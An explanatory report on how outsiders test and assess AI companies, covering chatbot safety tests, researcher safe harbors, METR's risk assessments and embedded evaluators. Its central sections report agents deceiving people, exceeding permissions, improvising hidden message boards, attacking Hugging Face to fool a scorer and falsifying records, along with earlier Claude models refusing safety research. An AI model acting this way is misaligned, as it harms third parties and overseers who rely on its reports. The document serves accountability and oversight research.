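Lawsuits have so far revealed the most about individual users. By March 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen suits over deaths and other harm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*). The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Both sides' counts could be correct. If OpenAI's systems did flag his messages, the company had a running measure of the danger he was in, and it presumably has the same measure for every other user.

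These cases do not yet seem to have produced an archive of internal studies like Haidt's collection on Meta. The suits against Meta took years to produce one, and a dozen states are now suing OpenAI over its safety measures, so more documents may follow.

A judge made OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. Lawyers and their experts can search the conversations for copied articles, but the court's confidentiality rules bar anyone from using them to study the users' wellbeing.

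## What outsiders can learn from AI systems already in use

Outsiders who can't read other people's conversations with a chatbot can still start their own, without a contract, and choose the questions themselves.

### How a black-box test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a chatbot responds to depressed teenagers. She first decides what would count as a bad answer, ideally in writing and before she has seen any. She writes perhaps 60 messages that such a teenager might send, and sends each one many times because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. Clinicians grade the answers, or another AI model does, once she has checked its grades against theirs. She publishes the messages, the dates she sent them and the version of the model so that others can repeat the test.

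She also has to choose between the company's app and its API. With the API, she can send thousands of messages automatically and often pick an exact version of the model, but the company may have built some safeguards only into the app. The app shows her what users see, but it is harder to automate, and the company can change it overnight.

A test like this can show that a behaviour occurs and how often those messages produce it. It can also show the effect of a single detail. If she changes only the name on a job application and the chatbot's assessment is lower on average over many repetitions, the name caused the difference. Black-box testing is therefore well suited to studying bias.

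Outside testing is worse at finding rare behaviour than common behaviour. Anthropic found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300. An outsider would need about 3,900 conversations like those of real users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case. If a clinician took five minutes to grade each, the grading would take 325 hours and could easily cost more than using the model.

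The test also can't show how many people encounter the behaviour, because only the company has records of what users ask. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them.

An outside researcher usually cannot tell why a chatbot did what it did. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that when a chatbot refuses to answer, the cause may be a filter that checks users' messages, the model itself or the app. To trace bad behaviour to a model's training, the researcher would need access to that training. She also cannot learn anything directly about the company's unreleased models.

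### Three outside tests from 2025

Despite these limits, outsiders have checked some of the companies' claims. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, an older model, but it didn't publish the test behind this figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent both models the same 120 messages on subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In *The Illusion of AI Safety*, published that October, it reported that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52.

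This difference is too small to show that GPT-5 was worse. If the two models were equally likely to give a harmful answer, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. But if GPT-5 had been 25% better on these messages, it would have given about 39 harmful answers, far fewer than the 63 it gave. The campaigners wrote the messages and judged the answers, and OpenAI used a different test, so their results conflict with OpenAI's figure but don't prove it false.

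OpenAI replied that the group had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the company had improved the product since early October. The use of the API is a good reason not to apply the 63 to ChatGPT's users, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, since the group tested both in the same way. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published its own finding that the August version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in only 77% of difficult conversations about self-harm.

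AI companies say that their chatbots direct people at risk of suicide to help. A more careful study of the same subject added to that claim without contradicting it. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, asked 13 clinicians to rate how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, collecting 9,000 answers, and published the results in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025.

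ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered questions in the highest of the five risk levels. But in the next level down, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. The chatbots handled the highest and lowest risk levels much as a clinician would, but barely distinguished between the levels in the middle. Gemini was more cautious, but it also often refused to answer harmless questions about statistics. Anthropic said it would review the study.

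Direct answers can be harmless, so the 78% is not a rate of harm. The study may also have made the chatbots look safer than they are, because it sent single questions with no prior conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that same month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

The third test measured reliability. Perplexity, a company that sells an AI search assistant, claimed on its website that its "Deep Research" mode was 93.9% accurate. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked four assistants about the news in 14 languages and checked about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of all answers and in 30% of Perplexity's. Gemini had the highest rate, 76%, mostly because of poor sourcing.

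Both figures for Perplexity could be right. The company got its figure by testing a slower, more thorough mode on short questions with one correct answer. The broadcasters asked the kinds of questions people ask about the news, and counted a missing or misleading source as a problem even if the facts were correct. Their figure is more useful to someone who reads the news through an assistant. But broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, and other journalists might have graded less strictly. Reuters noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had already said they were trying to solve the problem of invented facts.

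The companies have since replaced the models in all three tests, so none of these numbers describes a current product. An outside group has to pay to repeat the whole test for each new model, while the company can run its own tests automatically.

### Terms of service, suspensions and silent changes

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force in late November 2026 forbids users to bypass Claude's safeguards, or instruct it to produce harmful outputs, without the company's prior authorisation. It also forbids asking for methods of suicide. Read literally, these rules could cover some tests of how Claude responds to people in danger. Anthropic may limit, suspend or close the account of anyone it suspects of a violation.

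The same policy revision banned sustained cruelty towards Claude. According to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, Anthropic said this ban does not apply to "model testing and research". The rule on safeguards has no such exception. A researcher can ask for authorisation, but this gives the company a say in which questions she may study.

Longpre and colleagues, most of whom do this kind of research, knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers cannot check how often this happened or whether the companies had good reasons. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without explanation while he was testing whether its image generator copied existing works. The suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars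 because Midjourney gave no refunds, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

Losing a Google account can be worse, since the same account may hold 20 years of email. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* reports that Google suspended some developers by mistake while they were experimenting with its AI tools. Google has since changed the terms of one of these tools, Antigravity, so that users who violate them lose access only to Antigravity. The developers were not safety researchers, who would be more likely to set off the same filters.

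Lawsuits are a more remote danger. The American laws that matter most are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets a company sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets it sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Companies have used such laws against software security researchers. In 2024 OpenAI told a court that *The New York Times* had in effect hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright case.

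The US Copyright Office declined to grant AI researchers an exemption from Section 1201, partly because it thought the section doesn't apply to several common testing techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that the Office's view gives researchers a defence, but that other techniques may still be risky. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but a study of whether a chatbot is biased may not qualify, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

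Longpre and colleagues say these risks also lead some researchers to pick milder subjects or wait for somebody else to go first. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone who gave up, and the true effect could be larger.

A company can also change a model without telling its users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it planned to secretly limit the model's help with developing rival AI models. A critic quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* said this could have hindered outside evaluators, who would not have known they were testing a weakened model. After researchers protested, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. If the limits had stayed secret, an outsider could have tested the model correctly and still reported that it was less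 capable, and so less dangerous, than it was.

### A safe harbor for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies commit to protecting good-faith research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for the same commitment, according to Stanford HAI.

In the first, legal part, the company would promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their tests. The rules, which come from software security, would require researchers to respect other people's privacy, avoid damaging systems, report flaws promptly, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves at the time. A company can't waive criminal law, so the government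 would still need to protect researchers who run some tests, such as checking whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material.

The second part protects researchers' accounts, because a promise not to sue is little help to someone who can no longer log in. Longpre and colleagues suggest two approaches. In one, the company lets an independent body, such as a university or a nonprofit, approve researchers in advance. That body gets its own access keys, shares them with the people it approves, and is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already approves applicants for Meta's data in a similar way. In the other, the company keeps control of access but lets suspended researchers appeal, preferably with independent review, and restores their accounts if the research was legitimate.

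Advance approval suits large projects, and an appeal suits a lone researcher who finds a problem by chance. But a company that chooses which universities may approve researchers could still exclude its critics, so Longpre and colleagues want a public research programme to help choose the universities. Brundage and colleagues also support a safe harbor that protects researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. They think companies could offer most of it by contract without waiting for a law.

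### Reporting flaws, on the model of software security

Protecting people who test AI systems doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the problems they find. In 2023 a group of mostly Google DeepMind researchers found that ChatGPT could reveal personal information from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. Software companies have handled reports of security holes this way for decades, but AI companies had no common procedure for reports of flaws in their models.

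Some of the people who found that flaw later joined more than 30 researchers in proposing a system for reporting AI flaws, according to WIRED's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Longpre was again a lead author. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal's three parts: a standard form for reports, a safe harbor like the one proposed in 2024, and a center that passes reports on to every company affected and keeps a public record of fixes. The center matters because a flaw in one model often exists in others with similar training. Usually, a researcher either emails one company and may never hear back, or posts the flaw on social media.

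*FLARE-AI*, a follow-up by an overlapping group, compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Many of the researchers the group consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their alternative is a website with a single form that requires only six answers. When it opened in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so the centre proposed in 2025 did not yet fully exist.

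### What companies had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI has moved furthest. It extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. In March 2026 it announced a *Safety Bug Bounty*, which pays for reports of serious safety problems even if they are not security holes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the programme excludes ways around OpenAI's content rules that have no clear effect on safety, and OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay for flaws that directly harm users.

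| Company | Permission to test | Where to report flaws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection that includes academic research on model safety; a vetted network of testers whom it commissions | Separate reward programmes for security and for safety |
| Anthropic | Prior authorisation for bypassing safeguards; vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted ones | A security programme on HackerOne; an email address and a button in the app for harmful or biased answers |
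| Google | Rewards for three of the four kinds of attack on its AI products that it defines | Its vulnerability programme, with separate channels for harmful content |

None of the three is known to have let an independent body approve researchers or decide their appeals, which was the most important part of the 2024 proposal.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to exempt good-faith research from their terms of service "on a limited basis" and not to sue over it. The promise covers research into any "unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include bias, but only if the research is reported to the company. It has no clause on suspended accounts or appeals.

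Help Net Security's launch report, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), names no company that had adopted the safe-harbor promise. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. Some testers in OpenAI's network work as little as five to ten hours a year, on tasks OpenAI assigns.

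### Does open testing help wrongdoers?

Companies have a serious reason to be careful, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher and anyone who reads about a way around a safeguard can use it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had closed the accounts of several scientists using Claude to work on dangerous diseases. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* relays the company's statement that it had found no concrete instance of a scientist with harmful aims. In each case it suspected ties to the government or military of a banned country, or that the user had deliberately tried to hide their identity or location. If the company can't distinguish vaccine researchers from weapons researchers, it may also be unable to identify safety testers.

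Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects people based on what they do, which someone can check afterwards. A person who uses a chatbot's answer to commit fraud breaks the rules and loses the protection. Criminals already ignore the terms of service, so the current rules mainly deter honest people. University approval would also give a company better evidence of who a user is than the conversations do.

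Delaying publication removes much of the second danger if the company can fix the flaw in time. But some weaknesses take much longer than 90 days to fix, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Warning one company also doesn't help a rival with the same flaw, which is a strong argument for the reporting centre. For the few subjects where one detailed answer could help someone cause mass deaths, it is reasonable to require approval in advance and keep the methods secret permanently.

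Most research on harm to users carries far less risk than research into weapons and hacking. A criminal gains nothing from learning that a chatbot misreports the news or answers some questions about suicide too readily. Companies could therefore let anyone test for such harms now, while keeping strict controls on the riskier research.

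## What outside assessors found inside AI companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR much deeper access than black-box testers have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the broadest attempt so far by outsiders to assess AI companies from inside.

### Could a company lose track of its own agents?

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. For example, a coding agent might use the company's computers to run extra copies of itself that nobody is monitoring.

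Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. Each company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose publicly. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but METR did not need their approval to publish it. Some earlier agreements had required that approval.

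METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, its *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were clearly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or appear to finish, the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents, drawn from public documents such as system cards, companies' private reports to METR and METR's own tests. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

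METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

This conclusion is about what the agents could have done, and much of the evidence for it came from the companies. But no single company could have written the report, because rivals would hardly have shown one another their internal models and lists of incidents. METR also assessed each company's use of AI at a given time instead of one model at its release, which suits the risk better because staff may use a model for months before the public does.

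### What the companies could keep out

METR openly acknowledges the project's weaknesses. It let a company leave without public notice until the company approved the disclosure of any of its unpublished information. A company could therefore read METR's private report and leave if it disliked it. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether others started and then left. If six had taken part and the two with the worst private reports had left, the public report might look the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the conclusions apply only to the four named companies, not to the whole industry.

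The option to leave probably mattered even for those four companies. METR would have lost months of work if a company withdrew, so it had a reason to keep its criticism within what the companies would tolerate.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR marked a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that decision subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. This makes the conclusions harder to check, but not much less likely to be right, because METR's staff had seen the missing details. The unmarked removals matter mainly to readers who don't trust METR's judgement, since they can't see where the gaps are. Marking every gap would take a company almost no effort, and Anthropic did so in a 2025 risk report.

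METR left out of its report some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question. Omitting weak claims is normal, but METR says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions, and that need gave it an extra reason to omit only the unflattering ones. The report therefore probably makes the companies look slightly better than they looked to METR. Its warnings deserve nearly full weight, but readers should be slightly more sceptical of its reassurances, including the claim that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so readers cannot tell from the report which is the most careless.

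METR volunteered all of this, while companies rarely admit in a system card that the writers held back criticism. But outside assessors also have an audience to please. In the Progress Report, which it addressed to its supporters, METR called the project "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date" and mentioned none of these limits.

### What happened at Hugging Face

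After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test designers estimate that they mistakenly included programs that can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and that these make up 30% to 40% of the total.

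OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the automated scorer to also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

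The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anybody.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents.

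In July The Decoder relayed OpenAI's account that the attack was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded from the investigation that the agents were targeting the scorer more than the solutions. Locking up the answers to prevent a repeat won't stop agents that are trying to deceive whatever checks their work. Some agents had also begun to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries, although all those the investigators found were small trials. Where agents gave a reason for altering records, it was always to trick the scorer, never people.

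OpenAI's own report drew on the outsiders' work, so it is hard to say which of these findings the company would have published without them.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample had too many attackers to show how many agents learned of the plan and stayed out of it. The investigators pointed out gaps like this in their drafts. OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits in August and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

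To check that their transcripts weren't missing anything large, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The academics who used Facebook's data through Social Science One had no such check.

The three investigators gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, because there was too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the average transcript was two million tokens, one person would have needed about 65 years to read them all full-time.

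GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, accounted for about 5% of the agents, and an internal research model accounted for nearly all the others. One of the AI readers described an agent submitting malicious code under an innocent label but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but can't rule it out.

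The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because they rest on fairly simple searches of the data. The account of the agents' goals depends more on excerpts that an AI model selected. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents it was evaluating, and an open-weight one could have run on OpenAI's computers without any transcript leaving the company.

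OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. At OpenAI's request, one question was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because an impossible task drives agents to cheat, but a company would presumably rather discuss a flawed test than its own training. The investigators could not look into the message boards that agents had used since May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

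OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR wrote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of its wording and redactions.

A day before METR agreed to these terms, it published a list of what a thorough investigation would need. The table compares The Decoder's summary of that list with what the investigators got.

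| What METR asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
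| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| For deeper work, retraining with parts of the data removed | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had also said that a narrower investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner, and this one did. It is good evidence of what the agents did over a few days in July. But it doesn't explain how OpenAI's training produced agents that behave like this, or show whether the company's remedies address the cause, so readers can't use it to judge how likely this is to happen again. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the research model either. But the company says it encrypted the model, and doesn't say it deleted it, so investigators could presumably still run it if OpenAI agreed.

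### Marking Anthropic's homework

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same danger in a newer model. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that a model could take over scientific research, including research on AI.

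| Review | Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | A main objection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Yes | The models might have bad aims without ever writing them down in their reasoning | METR's list of issues shrank from 23 to 12 |
| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Yes | The model might recognise tests and behave better in them | METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones |
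| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Yes, but because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report | Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey |

The most useful result came from a question METR asked Anthropic in 2025 about Claude's training. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic reads this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to keep them out of the text but still have them. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts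 of its report. Anthropic had all the information it needed to discover this on its own, but nobody there seems to have checked until METR asked.

In March METR listed misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 had missed. For example, the model cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tests and its predecessor in five, although METR had checked the two models differently. Anthropic also told METR privately about flaws in an Anthropic experiment on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks. The flaws had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR found the lower ability slightly reassuring, but the flaws made it more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

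In the survey that METR criticised in May, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic relied on employees' opinions because most of its tests had become too easy for the model. At first, three of the 16 said that replacement within three months was likely, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic acknowledged in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never answered the question directly.

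The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that the chance was below 50%, so Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result even if all 16 had privately put it at 40%. Anthropic also followed up only with the employees who had given worrying answers, so any changes they made could only lower the number of worrying answers.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because its own tests had found the model incapable of such work, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. In March, METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use is not available when a company decides whether to release a model. All three reviews came out after release, so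 they could not have informed that decision.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the March and May reviews, whereas no company could block the *Frontier Risk Report*. But Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the documents. Readers could therefore have noticed a veto and suspected that the review was unfavorable, like the buyers of Grossman's apples. A company that left the *Frontier Risk Report* would have given the public no such clue. Anthropic's check led METR to rephrase one minor point in March and nothing in May, and METR wants to end the veto.

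METR also published two versions of each of these reviews, one of the document as Anthropic first sent it and one that took later corrections into account. METR (2026) recommends the version based on the original, which shows what the company got wrong before anyone pointed it out.

Most of the known changes were to Anthropic's documents. Making an argument clearer shortens METR's list of issues without making a model safer. METR also recommended changes in practice, such as monitoring nearly all of the activity of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, instead of 10%. A shorter list of issues doesn't show whether the company followed such advice.

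Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. METR's doubts may not have influenced this change, since models had also become more capable. METR reviewed the report's section on this danger in October and its section on automated research in November.

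Anthropic disclosed in the same report that its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, had an 11-month gap that the company had not noticed at the time. ai.rud.is links the gap to a worse rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. METR, which says it lacks expertise in such weapons, had not reviewed the sections on them in the previous risk report, so its agreement on other risks was no check on those classifiers.

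Reviewers also can't tell from a document whether a safeguard works. In 2026 outsiders spent three weeks at Anthropic and another three at OpenAI testing the systems that monitor the companies' agents. METR's *Updates* reports that both times they found weaknesses the company had missed.

### A government institute as assessor

The UK AI Security Institute is better placed than METR to assess the weapons-related dangers of AI. It is part of the government's technology department, so it can consult government specialists in weapons and cyber attacks, who may know things they could not tell a nonprofit like METR.

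METR's reviews and reports include two examples of the institute's work. Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report on Opus 4.6 that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the institute's tests. The refusals had not significantly hindered Anthropic's own research, so the company might have thought them rarer if it had relied only on its own experience. METR also cites the institute's incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber tests when it notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

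The institute is part of the British government, but it is not a regulator and can't stop a release. No British law requires a company to hand over a model for testing, so the institute, like METR, depends on the companies' consent. METR could only complain if a company refused, but the government could legislate against the company or stop buying its products.

The institute has also protected companies from comparison. When it published test results for five publicly available models in May 2024, it called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so readers could not tell which company had made which. It has since named models in some of its results, including a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it tested jointly with its American counterpart.

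The institute is publicly funded but still has reasons to be tactful. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using AI in public services. A government may worry about losing a company's investment, much as METR has to worry about losing access to a company's models.

The institute also has stronger reasons than METR to keep its findings secret. If it discovers that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, it should tell the developer and the security services, and probably nobody else until the developer has fixed the problem. The public then has to trust the institute much as it would otherwise have to trust the company. However, members of Parliament can question ministers about the institute's work, in private if necessary, a power they don't have over METR or OpenAI.

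## The terms offered to embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company for a time, with access to its internal models, records or staff. Until the autumn of 2026, METR worked inside AI companies on separate projects, each with its own terms and end date. Embedded evaluators would stay longer and see more. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them, and by late November both companies had signed agreements. Anthropic's agreement with METR is fairly close to what its chief executive promised, but OpenAI's agreements are much narrower than its promise.

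### Two promises in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.

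Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the practical details. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

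Amodei conceded the need for this. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he said (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because a bank doesn't choose its supervisors and can't remove them.

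Sam Altman replied on X that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month, OpenAI said that assessors should control their findings but should agree with the company on scope and access before any testing, Reuters reported. This promises less than employee-like access, because an employee working on one project can notice a problem in another that an assessor with an agreed scope may never see.

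### Anthropic pays its first evaluator

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test the models and their safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work but says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

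Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which appeared on the day of the announcement, includes the condition that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture seems to fail that condition. The letter also asks for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

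The joint business is a bigger worry than the fee. Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, so a report that Claude is unsafe could drive away its own customers. Accenture's size is an advantage, because it could survive a quarrel with Anthropic that might ruin a small evaluation company.

AFP notes that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That leaves out friendships and donors who have invested in Anthropic, as do the open letter's three conditions on ownership, business and pay. But those friends and donors can't edit METR's reports, whereas Anthropic may be able to edit Faculty's.

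### Who has the last word on a report?

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The original claim rests on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms it for firms that have not worked with the company before.

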